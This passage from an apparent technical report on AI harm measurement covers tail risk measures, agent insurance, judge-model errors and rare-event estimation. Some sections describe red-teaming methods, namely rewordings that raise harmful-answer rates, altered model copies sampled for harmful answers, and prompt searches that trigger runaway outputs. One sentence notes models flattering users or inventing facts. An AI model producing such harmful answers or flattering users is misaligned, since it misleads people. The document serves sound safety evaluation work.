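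The extra 0.3 arises because the pool must use a single trial threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum formula for CVaR, while each model measured separately can use its own best threshold. Those thresholds are 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B, and each model's CVaR is 1. For any fixed t, the formula's value for the pool is the average of its values for the two models. The pool's best threshold is 0, where the formula gives the mean harm divided by 0.05. That is 1.6 for Model A and 1 for Model B, which average 1.3.

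The argument works for any populations, so the CVaR of a pool is never below the weighted average of the separate CVaRs. In other words, CVaR is *concave* in the probability distribution. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) notes that spectral measures are too, because they are mixtures of CVaRs. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Jensen gaps and the decomposition principle*, call this property mixture concavity and interpret it as meaning that extra randomization adds risk.

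Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, put averaging and pooling into one chain of inequalities:

CVaR of the averaged harms ≤ average of the two CVaRs ≤ CVaR of the pool.

If Models A and B fail on different prompts, the three numbers are 0.99, 1 and 1.3. Acciaio and Svindland also prove that, apart from a technical continuity condition, the mean is the only law-invariant convex risk measure for which pooling never raises the result above the average. They also construct coherent measures that aren't concave.

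*A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that VaR is neither convex nor concave under pooling. At level 0.95, Model A's VaR is 1 and Model B's is 0, and the pool's is 0 because only 4.05 percent of the pooled outputs are harmful. At level 0.97, each model's VaR is unchanged, but the pool's is 1. Acciaio and Svindland add that a pool's VaR never exceeds the larger of the separate VaRs. A merged benchmark can therefore hide a category with a high VaR, but its VaR can't be higher than that of its worst category.

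Suppose a benchmark pools equal numbers of insult and medical prompts. One chatbot behaves like Model A on the insult prompts and like Model B on the medical ones. Another causes harm of 1.1 on 8 percent of the prompts in each category.

| CVaR at 0.95 | Insult prompts | Medical prompts | Merged benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Rival | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

By CVaR, the chatbot is safer in each category, but the rival is safer on the merged benchmark. This can't happen with the mean if both models face the same mix of prompts. It happens with CVaR because the worst 5 percent of the merged list can include a larger share of one category than of another. For the chatbot, it contains the worst 8 percent of the insult answers and the worst 2 percent of the medical ones.

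So a tester can't recover the merged CVaR from the category CVaRs, and averaging them gives a figure that may be too low. The merged CVaR also depends on the proportions of the categories. If a category supplies a tenth of the prompts, half of its answers could fill the whole 5 percent tail. Adding harmless prompts lowers the merged figure. A report should therefore give the results and number of prompts for each category alongside the merged figure.

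### The units that insurers choose

Insurers have to choose a unit because a policy must define what it covers. Existing rules for financial firms use large units. Blier-Wong and Lauzier note that the EU's Solvency II rules use VaR to limit the change in an insurer's capital over a year, the Swiss Solvency Test does the same with expected shortfall (CVaR), and the revised Basel rules apply expected shortfall to each trading desk. Work on AI agents, models that act through software tools, has mostly started from much smaller units.

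The smallest unit is a single action. In Chen (2026), *Insuring Every Action*, the insured unit is one tool call with side effects, such as a refund or a database change. Before the agent acts, the system sets aside a reserve for the action from a fixed budget. If the budget can't cover the reserve, the system substitutes a safer action, such as a draft for a person to approve. An agent gains nothing by splitting one refund into five, because all five draw on the same budget.

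Chen also shows how to bound total losses using reserves for individual actions. Each action has a small permitted probability that its loss exceeds its reserve. If these probabilities add up to at most 5 percent, then with a probability of at least 95 percent the running total of losses never exceeds the running total of reserves. This is true even if the failures are related, provided that each reserve keeps to its permitted probability given everything that has happened so far. But the reserves have to be large. If the 5 percent is split evenly over 1,000 actions, each action gets 0.005 percent, so its reserve has to cover its loss with a probability of at least 99.995 percent.

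Xu and colleagues use a larger unit, the episode, which combines a customer, a task and a record of the agent's actions. They argue that a model alone isn't an insurable unit, because the same model may be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. They apply CVaR twice. Within an episode, a risk score combines the average over all the agent's actions with the average over the riskiest ones. Across episodes, the premium includes a charge proportional to the CVaR of the loss at the 0.95 level. In 1,000 real records of coding agents, stopping or reviewing risky episodes cut the CVaR over episodes by 72 percent, to about $3,100. The dollar amounts come from rules that Xu and colleagues based on public incidents, not from insurance claims.

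Because CVaR is subadditive, the CVaRs of the individual episodes add up to at least the CVaR of the insurer's total loss. Charging each customer the full CVaR of their own episode is therefore cautious, and far too cautious if failures are independent. Lower charges rely on diversification, which a failure shared by many episodes can remove.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, measures a whole workflow instead. Each day, a simulated company forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Replacing people with AI at all three stages improved ordinary days but added a small chance of extreme failure. In one simulation, VaR at 0.95 fell from 42.8 to 30.6 while expected shortfall rose from 50.5 to 63.1. In another, where the workflow moves between states such as minor and major failure, full use of AI was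 worse on both measures.

The parameters are invented, and the unit of the first simulation's total is unclear. The total seems to be the sum of a forecasting error in percent and two durations, since adding them would give the reported average of 13. An underestimate of demand could then cancel out a slow delivery. Looking at the whole workflow is still useful, because a test of any one stage would miss failures that pass from one stage to the next.

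The largest unit is all of an insurer's customers together. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials. It identifies dependence on a few model providers as the one new problem. Insurers can normally pool losses because they are independent, but a faulty update to a widely used model affects every company that relies on it at the same time. The paper found no public product that covers this accumulation across insurers. Munich Re's aiSure, which backs AI companies' performance guarantees, limits the exposure under each guarantee, but Leung and colleagues say such limits don't solve the problem for the market as a whole.

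The urgency of the problem is uncertain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges this accumulation risk to be low at present, or manageable by excluding it from policies, but predicts it will grow quickly as companies come to depend on a few providers. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, November 2026) reports a similar warning from the insurance broker Aon about failures at major technology providers.

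One possible remedy that Leung and colleagues list is for customers to spread their work over several providers. But the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn in their research that losses can be correlated even when the providers differ, as Rosanes (2026) describes in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, reports the same concern about systems that only look independent.

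Even truly independent providers may not lower the measured risk. If an operator splits Model B's traffic between two providers, each with its own trigger that strikes on 0.1 percent of days, harm occurs on about 0.2 percent of days but usually affects only half the outputs. The CVaR of the daily total at level 0.95 is still 1,000,000, because all the harmful days fall within the worst 5 percent. At level 0.999, which covers the worst day in a thousand, CVaR falls from 50 million to about 25 million. An insurer that wants to reward customers for using several providers has to choose a level that suits the unit, which for days is much higher than 0.95.

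## How much data the tail needs

Raising the level of a risk measure focuses it on rarer harms but leaves fewer outputs to estimate it from. In a test of 1,000 outputs, the tail contains 50 outputs at level 0.95, 10 at 0.99, and one at 0.999.

### The few outputs that count

To estimate conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α from n outputs, one averages the losses of the worst n(1 − α). Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, point out that value at risk (VaR) often uses even less of the data. With 100,000 simulated losses, CVaR at 0.99 averages the largest 1,000, while VaR depends only on the few losses near the 99,000th smallest.

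If harm is rare, though, most outputs in the tail are harmless. Of the 50 outputs in Model B's tail at 0.95, on average one has harm 50 and the rest have harm 0. Every estimate then depends on how many failures the test happens to contain.

| Failures in 1,000 outputs from Model B | Probability | Estimated mean | Estimated CVaR at 0.95 | Estimated CVaR at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
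| 1 | 37% | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.10 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.15 or more | 3 or more | 15 or more |

The estimates in the second row are correct. The test finds none of Model B's failures with probability 0.999^1,000, or 37 percent, and in that case Model B looks perfectly safe by every measure. The same test of Model A finds about 80 harmful outputs and almost always gives the correct CVaR of 1. For Model B, the relative error of CVaR is no larger than that of the mean, because the two are proportional when harm is sparse.

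A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.3 percent, 1,000 outputs would contain no failures only about 5 percent of the time, so a tester who sees none can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.3 percent. In general, the limit after n outputs without a failure is about 3/n. If the worst possible harm is 50 and the failure rate is 0.3 percent, CVaR at 0.95 could be as high as 50 × 0.003 / 0.05 = 3. Ruling out a rate as high as Model B's 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value takes about 100 failures, and so about 100,000 outputs.

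These figures assume that outputs are independent, which isn't true when a test samples many answers to the same prompt. Suppose that 0.1 percent of prompts always trigger Model B's harm. A test of 100 prompts with 1,000 answers each has 100,000 outputs, but it has about a 90 percent chance of missing the harm, the same as a test of 100 prompts with one answer each.

### What one extreme score does

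Suppose a test of Model A gives exactly 80 of 1,000 outputs a harm score of 1. The table shows how each estimate would change if one of the harmless outputs had a much higher score instead.

| Estimate | Original test | One score becomes 50 | One score becomes 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 1 | 1.98 | 10.98 |
| Maximum | 1 | 50 | 500 |

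The mean moves by the extra harm divided by n. CVaR moves about 1/(1 − α) times as much, here 20 times, because it averages over the worst 50 outputs instead of all 1,000. The maximum becomes the new score.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, derived how much one added loss shifts estimates of VaR and CVaR in large samples. The shift in VaR is limited however large the loss is, while the shift in CVaR grows in proportion to the loss. Their example uses 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio, which had a VaR of $8.9 million and a CVaR of $9.3 million at level 0.99. By their formula, one additional loss of $20 million raises CVaR by about 12 percent.

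The result for VaR requires a unique quantile, which harm scores often don't have. If exactly 50 of 1,000 outputs have harm 50 and the rest have harm 0, VaR at 0.95 is 0 and CVaR is 50. One more output with harm 50 raises VaR to 50 and leaves CVaR unchanged.

Fitting a curve to the scores doesn't remove CVaR's sensitivity to a single large loss. When Cont and colleagues fitted a bell curve and calculated CVaR from it, the effect of an added loss grew with the square of its size. The fitted curve can also give a badly wrong CVaR. A bell curve centred on zero with the right spread gives a CVaR at 0.95 of 0.58 for Model A and 3.26 for Model B, although the true value for both is 1.

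### Robust or subadditive

Cont and colleagues call an estimator *robust* if a small change in the loss distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, however large the sample. They proved that an average of quantiles with smoothly spread weights is robust only if it gives no weight to the quantiles closest to 0 and 1. Subadditivity requires weights that never fall as harm rises, so the worst outputs must have the largest weight, and no such average can be both robust and subadditive.

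One alternative is to cut off the end of the tail, for example by averaging the quantiles from 0.95 to 0.999. This estimator is robust but isn't coherent, and it gives 0 for Model B. If the cut removes much less than one output's share of the sample, the result is almost the same as CVaR, so the theoretical difference may not show up in a real test.

Emmer and colleagues reply that large losses in finance and insurance are facts, not outliers. An insurer may even record its large claims more accurately than its small ones. Emmer and colleagues also object that people use CVaR because it is sensitive to the size of large losses.

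The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a small change. Cont and colleagues count a change to 0.1 percent of outputs as small, whether the harm of those outputs goes from 0 to 1 or from 0 to a million. Emmer and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, the average amount by which scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Turning a harmless model into Model B moves the scores by 0.05 on average. CVaR at 0.95 can't change by more than 20 times the Wasserstein distance, so it is robust by this standard.

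The reply from insurance holds for AI harm only if the extreme scores are real. An insurer investigates a large claim before paying it, but a judge model's score of 50 may go into the average unchecked.

### When the judge is wrong

False alarms cause the most error when a model is safe, because nearly all its outputs are harmless and any of them could be a false alarm. For example, a judge might give a score of 50 to 1 percent of harmless outputs and score all the others correctly.

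| Summary | Model A, true | Model A, measured | Model B, true | Model B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 1 | 10.0 | 1 | 11.0 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 1 | 46.1 | 5 | 50 |
| Maximum | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Model B's measured mean is 11 times its true mean, and its VaR at 0.99 rises from 0 to 50. The order of the two models' means also reverses. Only one in 11 of Model B's outputs that score 50 is a real failure.

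Real judges are often worse than this. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge set-ups on conversations with AI companions. The set-ups wrongly flagged between 3 and 90 percent of the harmless conversations, with GPT-5.4 at 26 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9 percent. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two small judge models overestimated danger by a factor of 2.8 to 3.7 and agreed with human raters little more than expected by chance, so the paper treats its danger rates as upper bounds.

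False alarms are a bigger problem when a search for failures stops at the first flagged output. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 100 harmless attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recalculated the success rates of attacks on language models after allowing for false alarms. In one comparison, the attack that had looked the most successful ranked last. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each behavior.

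*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the problem in a working product. MagicSchool, a maker of AI tools for schools, used judge models to check its outputs for 21 kinds of failure. Over six months the judges recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, but a second judge model didn't confirm 94 percent of those failures. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day, although the product hadn't changed.

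The team rewrote the grading instructions to require clear failures, chose a judge model for each kind of failure, and in most cases counted a failure only if every run of the judge agreed, with up to five runs. On a fixed set of 2,482 test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Requiring agreement can also hide failures. If each run caught 90 percent of them independently, all five runs would agree on only 59 percent. To check for this, the team tested the new judges on 570 obvious failures that language models had generated and human reviewers had confirmed, and the judges caught all of them. But the smallest group had only 12 cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5 percent. The check also provides little evidence about subtle failures.

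### Correcting a judged rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The flagged rate is then

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity),

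and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the judge has a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 1, and it flags 1.099 percent of Model B's outputs. The formula gives (0.01099 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 0.001, which is the correct rate.

Without the correction, the flagged rate is higher than the true rate when the true rate is low and lower when it is high. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, the two rates are equal at about 9 percent, so nearly every well-behaved model would look worse than it is.

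The tester has to estimate the specificity from human-labelled outputs, and for rare harm this takes many labels. If the estimate were 0.992 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate for Model B would triple to 0.3 percent, and if it were 0.988, the rate would be negative. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 0.1 wide, but 0.1 is 100 times Model B's failure rate. By their variance formula, reducing the standard error to half of Model B's rate would take about 40,000 labelled harmless outputs.

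Having people read the flagged outputs usually takes less work. In a test of 10,000 outputs from Model B, the judge would flag about 110, and a reader could remove the roughly 100 false alarms. Removing them corrects the mean, VaR and CVaR together, whereas the formula corrects only a rate and has to be applied at each threshold if the scores are graded. Reading the flagged outputs doesn't find failures that the judge missed.

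Correcting for a judge's errors can also go wrong when a tester compares two models, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of test cases changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is really a failure. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the case where they also depend on which model wrote the answer. If a tester calibrates a judge on Model A, where its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but the rate on Model B's outputs is 1.2 percent, the corrected failure rate for Model B is 0.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

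Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has J = 1 and one that guesses has J = 0. Any error from sharing one calibration between models grows in proportion to 1/J. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Mistral Large as judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In such a case, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the J values and its uncertainty. Sharing a calibration is safe only if the difference is small, but a small difference doesn't prove that it is safe.

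### Scoring a forecast of the tail

A developer may want to forecast next month's tail and check the forecast afterwards. VaR is elicitable, meaning that forecasts can be scored with a penalty whose expected value is lowest for the true VaR. CVaR is not elicitable on its own.

Models A and B show why. Both have a CVaR of 1 at level 0.95, so if a suitable penalty existed, a forecast of 1 would have the lowest average penalty for each model. For the service that sends each prompt at random to one of the two, the average penalty for any forecast is the average of its penalties for the two models. A forecast of 1 would therefore be best for the service too, but the service's CVaR is 1.3.

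Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give penalties that work if the forecaster states both numbers. Rewritten for harm scores, one of them is

penalty = P + e^(−c) × (Z − c − 1), where Z = v + max(x − v, 0) / (1 − α).

Here x is the observed score, v is the forecast of VaR and c is the forecast of CVaR. P is the penalty for VaR described earlier. The average of Z is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which reaches its minimum, the CVaR, when v is the VaR. For any v, the second term is lowest when c equals the average of Z. The true VaR and CVaR therefore give the lowest average penalty. CVaR can't be scored alone because Z depends on the threshold v.

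For Model B at level 0.95, forecasting the true values (VaR 0 and CVaR 1) gives an average penalty of −0.32. Doubling the CVaR forecast to 2 raises the penalty to −0.22, and forecasting 0.05, the result of the faulty CVaR shortcut, raises it to about 0. This comparison works only if the test contains failures. In the 37 percent of 1,000-output tests that contain none, a forecast of zero harm gets the best score.

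A second difficulty is that the many valid penalties can rank two wrong forecasts differently. The penalty above also depends on the unit of harm, through e^(−c). Fissler and colleagues leave open which penalty regulators should use. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* adds that spectral measures whose weights change in finitely many steps can also be scored jointly with other quantities.

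Elicitability matters for comparing forecasts, but not for testing whether a single forecast is correct. Fissler and colleagues argue that comparison is more useful. They simulated 250 days of returns and gave a bank either a better or a worse model than the regulator's standard method. The traditional tests often accepted the worse model because they didn't compare it with the standard method. Fissler and colleagues also suggest making the bank prove that its model is better, as a drug company must prove that a new medicine works. Similarly, an AI developer could be required to show that its forecast is better than a simple one, such as last month's figure.

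Emmer and colleagues propose two simpler checks for CVaR, but both have trouble with sparse harm. The first scores the VaR forecast, then scores CVaR as the mean of the losses at or above it. This works for continuous losses, but for Model B it is the same faulty shortcut as before and gives 0.05. The second approximates CVaR by the average of four quantiles. At level 0.95 these are the 0.95, 0.9625, 0.975 and 0.9875 quantiles, which are all 0 for Model B. Emmer and colleagues also tell testers to inspect the highest losses by hand, and only that step would find Model B's failures. They concede that validating CVaR takes more data than validating VaR with the same certainty.

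Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, found that combining a model's losses with CVaR improves calibration (the match between predicted and actual frequencies) for tail events but worsens it for other events.

### How heavy the tail is

Scores on a fixed scale have a maximum, but harms counted in dollars or people may not, so the largest harms can be many times larger than any in the test. Extreme value theory describes such tails with the parameter γ, which finance texts often write as ξ and call the *tail index*. Some texts, including that of Emmer and colleagues, use that name for 1/γ. In a heavy tail, the share of outputs above a threshold x falls roughly as x^(−1/γ). Doubling x divides that share by about 4 if γ is 0.5, but only by about 2 if γ is 1.

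Suppose the tail follows this rule exactly, with a share of x^(−1/γ) above every x from 1 up. VaR at level u is then (1 − u)^(−γ), and averaging it over the levels from α to 1 gives

CVaR_α = VaR_α / (1 − γ).

For other heavy tails, the ratio of CVaR to VaR approaches 1/(1 − γ) as the level approaches 1.

| γ | CVaR divided by VaR, far out in the tail |
|---|---|
| 0 (for example, a bell curve) | 1 |
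| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Infinite, as is the mean |

If an agent's losses have a γ of 0.8 and a VaR of $10,000 at level 0.99, CVaR is about $50,000. If γ is really 0.9, CVaR is about $100,000. Zhou's pilot test of 2,000 prompts, described earlier, misestimated a change in γ by more than 0.2, an error large enough to make a CVaR estimate like this useless.

Heavy tails also slow down estimation. When the variance is finite, halving the error of an average takes four times as many outputs. When γ is above 0.5, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks only as n^(−(1 − γ)), so at γ = 0.8 halving it takes 32 times as many. VaR is easier to estimate in this case. According to a theorem that Emmer and colleagues cite, it is also subadditive far enough into the tail for independent losses with the same heavy-tailed distribution, but only if γ is at most 1.

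### Making rare answers common

A tester can estimate a rare failure rate from fewer outputs by making failures more common and then correcting for the change, a method called *importance sampling*. Suppose an altered copy of Model B does harm 50 on 10 percent of outputs, and the original is 100 times less likely to produce each of those harmful outputs. The tester samples 1,000 outputs from the copy, finds about 100 failures and counts each one as a hundredth of a failure. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.001, with a standard error of about 10 percent of that estimate. Ordinary sampling would need over 100,000 outputs to be as precise.

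Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate how likely a model is to answer a given harmful request. For each of five models, they made a copy that was more likely to answer harmfully and sampled from it. They weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original to its probability under the copy. The resulting estimate is right on average, but the ratios vary. If the copy rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original does produce, most estimates will miss it and a few will greatly overstate it. To limit this error, they used a tenth of the requests to choose a copy that was harmful enough but still close to the original.

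As a check, the researchers sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each of the 313 requests, more than three million per model. Estimates from 1,000 of the copy's answers generally matched those from the 10,000 ordinary ones. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with the largest reduction for the rarest behaviors, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for harmless but leading questions that could prompt two of the models to flatter the user or invent facts.

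The comparison left out requests with no failures among the 10,000 ordinary answers, so the evidence supports the method only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. The comparison did not test much smaller estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion mentioned earlier for Phi-4.

The table shows how many requests received at least one harmful answer. For the last two columns, the researchers took 100 of the requests and compared the original wording with whichever of 25 rewordings had the highest estimated probability of a harmful answer.

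| Model | One most-probable answer | 10,000 random answers | 100 answers, original wording | 100 answers, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 5% | 31% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | Not reported | Not reported |

Another AI model, Grok-3, wrote the rewordings, which mostly kept the meaning. Choosing the worst of 25 had about as much effect as giving the original wording 100 times as many attempts, although finding the worst one required estimating a probability for every rewording. So a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the tested model responds when other users word the same question differently.

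The 10,000-answer column also depends on a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge seems to have done better than that on Olmo-3-7B's answers. It flagged an answer for 17.9 percent of requests, so its false-alarm rate can't have been much above one in 50,000 if the rate was the same for every request. The other models may give more borderline answers, on which the judge could make more mistakes.

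The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering.

### Making rare prompts common

Eshra and colleagues look for rare prompts instead of rare answers, and need only to send prompts and read replies. Their method, RARETRAP, is the search described earlier, with prompts of about 40 tokens. They measured answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost completely. A computer can measure both directly, so judge error isn't a problem, but the harm is mostly wasted computing.

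The first batch has 1,000 prompts, and each later batch keeps the worst 100 and adds 900 new ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the method reached 20,000 tokens in the fourth batch, where 33.5 percent of the prompts passed that threshold. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, from 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary samples would contain about one such answer on average, and none 29 percent of the time.

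The thresholds between rounds are VaR estimates. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, VaR was 878 tokens at level 0.9, 1,719 at 0.99 and 8,118 at 0.999. In a heavy tail with constant γ, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies VaR by 10^γ. Here γ is about 0.3 for the first step and about 0.7 for the second. Extrapolating from the first step would have given a VaR of about 3,400 tokens at 0.999, less than half the estimate.

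The researchers tested ten open models and two closed ones. The table shows how much the estimated probability that an answer has at least 20,000 tokens depends on which model supplies the prompts' vocabulary.

| Model tested | Prompts from its own vocabulary | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.0182 |
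| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning effort) | Not tested | 0.0131 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | Not tested | 0.000335 |

Nemotron-Nano-9B looks far worse than GPT-OSS-20B when its prompts are drawn from its own vocabulary, but better when they are drawn from Qwen's. Both results can be correct, because they describe different populations of prompts. Eshra and colleagues call their probabilities "controlled reference measures", not deployment rates, and real users rarely send random strings of tokens. Claude's low figure partly reflects its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73 percent of the prompts in the first batch.

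The paper's headline figure of as few as 200 answers applies only when at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts trigger the behavior, which means the behavior isn't rare. For rarer behavior, the method needed 1,900 to 3,700 answers. In four settings where the researchers could also sample directly, the average of five runs agreed with the direct estimate. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much smaller probabilities, where direct sampling can't check the estimates.

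## The attitude to risk built into each measure

Even with unlimited data, a developer has to choose a measure, and with it an attitude to risk. That attitude can come from how much someone values each outcome or from how they weigh the possible outcomes against one another. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Buchak illustrates the two sources with two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing.

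### Curving the scale or weighting the ranks

A developer who is cautious in Alice's way changes the harm scale, replacing each score x with v(x), where v rises faster than x, and then takes the ordinary mean. This is *expected utility theory*, for which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms in the 1940s. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, calls it the reigning orthodoxy among decision theorists. With v(x) = x², the mean is 0.08 for Model A and 2.5 for Model B, so Model A is safer. Model A's harms are 80 times as common as Model B's, so Model A ranks as safer whenever harm 50 counts for more than 80 times as much as harm 1.

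A developer who is cautious in Bob's way keeps the scores unchanged and gives more weight to the worse ranks. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) builds a theory on this idea. According to a summary by the Experimental Economics Center (2006), Yaari's axioms hold exactly when a person ranks gambles by the area under f(G(t)), where G(t) is the probability of getting more than t and f is a continuous, nondecreasing function. A distortion measure uses the same formula, with harm in place of money. Spectral measures therefore correspond to the cautious preferences in Yaari's theory.

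Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows both kinds of caution. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

u(worse outcome) + r(p) × [u(better outcome) − u(worse outcome)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome, u is the value of each outcome and r is a nondecreasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. Buchak's main example is r(p) = p², which makes the coin flip worth only $25 to Bob. If the value of an output is minus its harm, the same function gives Model A a risk of 1 − 0.92² = 0.154 and Model B a risk of 50 × (1 − 0.999²) = 0.100. These are the expected worst scores of two outputs, because p² is the probability that both of two independent outputs are harmless. A developer who uses this r and also curves the scale would judge Model A safer once harm 50 counted for more than 77 times harm 1, instead of 80.

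The two kinds of caution respond differently to changes in a model.

| Change to Model B | Mean of squared scores | CVaR at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 50 |
| Harm twice as common | 5 | 50 |
| Harm twice as severe | 10 | 100 |

On a curved scale, doubling the frequency of a harm doubles the risk, and doubling its severity more than doubles the risk. With rank weights, doubling the severity doubles the risk, and doubling the frequency at most doubles it. A developer who thinks that two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one, however they come about, should therefore count deaths and take the mean.

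Curving the scale can also imply implausible caution when the stakes are large. Buchak describes a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people whose caution comes only from a curved scale. If such a person would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes the theorem as strong evidence that a curved scale can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Curved harm scales can also give extreme weight to large harms. With v(x) = e^(0.1x) − 1, harm 10 counts for 16 times as much as harm 1, but harm 100 counts for about 209,000 times as much.

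### Where one point of improvement counts

The table shows how much each summary would fall if a developer lowered the harm of one of the ten invented outputs by one point.

| Summary | Stereotyped remark, 1 to 0 | Diet advice, 3 to 2 | Painkiller dose, 10 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| VaR at 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spectral, weight 2u | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
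| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of squared scores | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The mean is risk-neutral because it counts a point of harm the same in every output. Value at risk (VaR) depends only on the output at the quantile, so improving the painkiller answer does not lower it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is risk-neutral within the tail and ignores harm outside it. The spectral weights rise gradually with rank, and here the worst output counts only about one and a half times as much as the stereotyped remark. On the squared scale it counts 19 times as much, because its weight depends on its score.

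With the maximum, only the painkiller answer matters, and its probability doesn't.

Economists usually call a person risk-averse if they never prefer the more spread-out of two gambles with the same average. VaR is not risk-averse in this sense, because it can fall when harm becomes more spread out around the same mean. If Model A did harm 8 on 1 percent of outputs instead of harm 1 on 8 percent, its mean harm would still be 0.08. At the 0.95 level, its CVaR would rise from 1 to 1.6, but its VaR would fall from 1 to 0.

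### The independence argument

Expected utility theory rests on an axiom called *independence*, which says that mixing the same third option into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. It leads to the main philosophical objection to tail measures:

1. A measure of harm should show which of two services is safer.
2. If two services give the same outputs on part of their traffic, that part can't make one safer than the other.
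3. So if Model A is safer than Model B, it's still safer when both are mixed with the same harmless outputs.
4. Tail measures can reverse the ranking when this happens.
5. So tail measures are unreliable guides to which service is safer.

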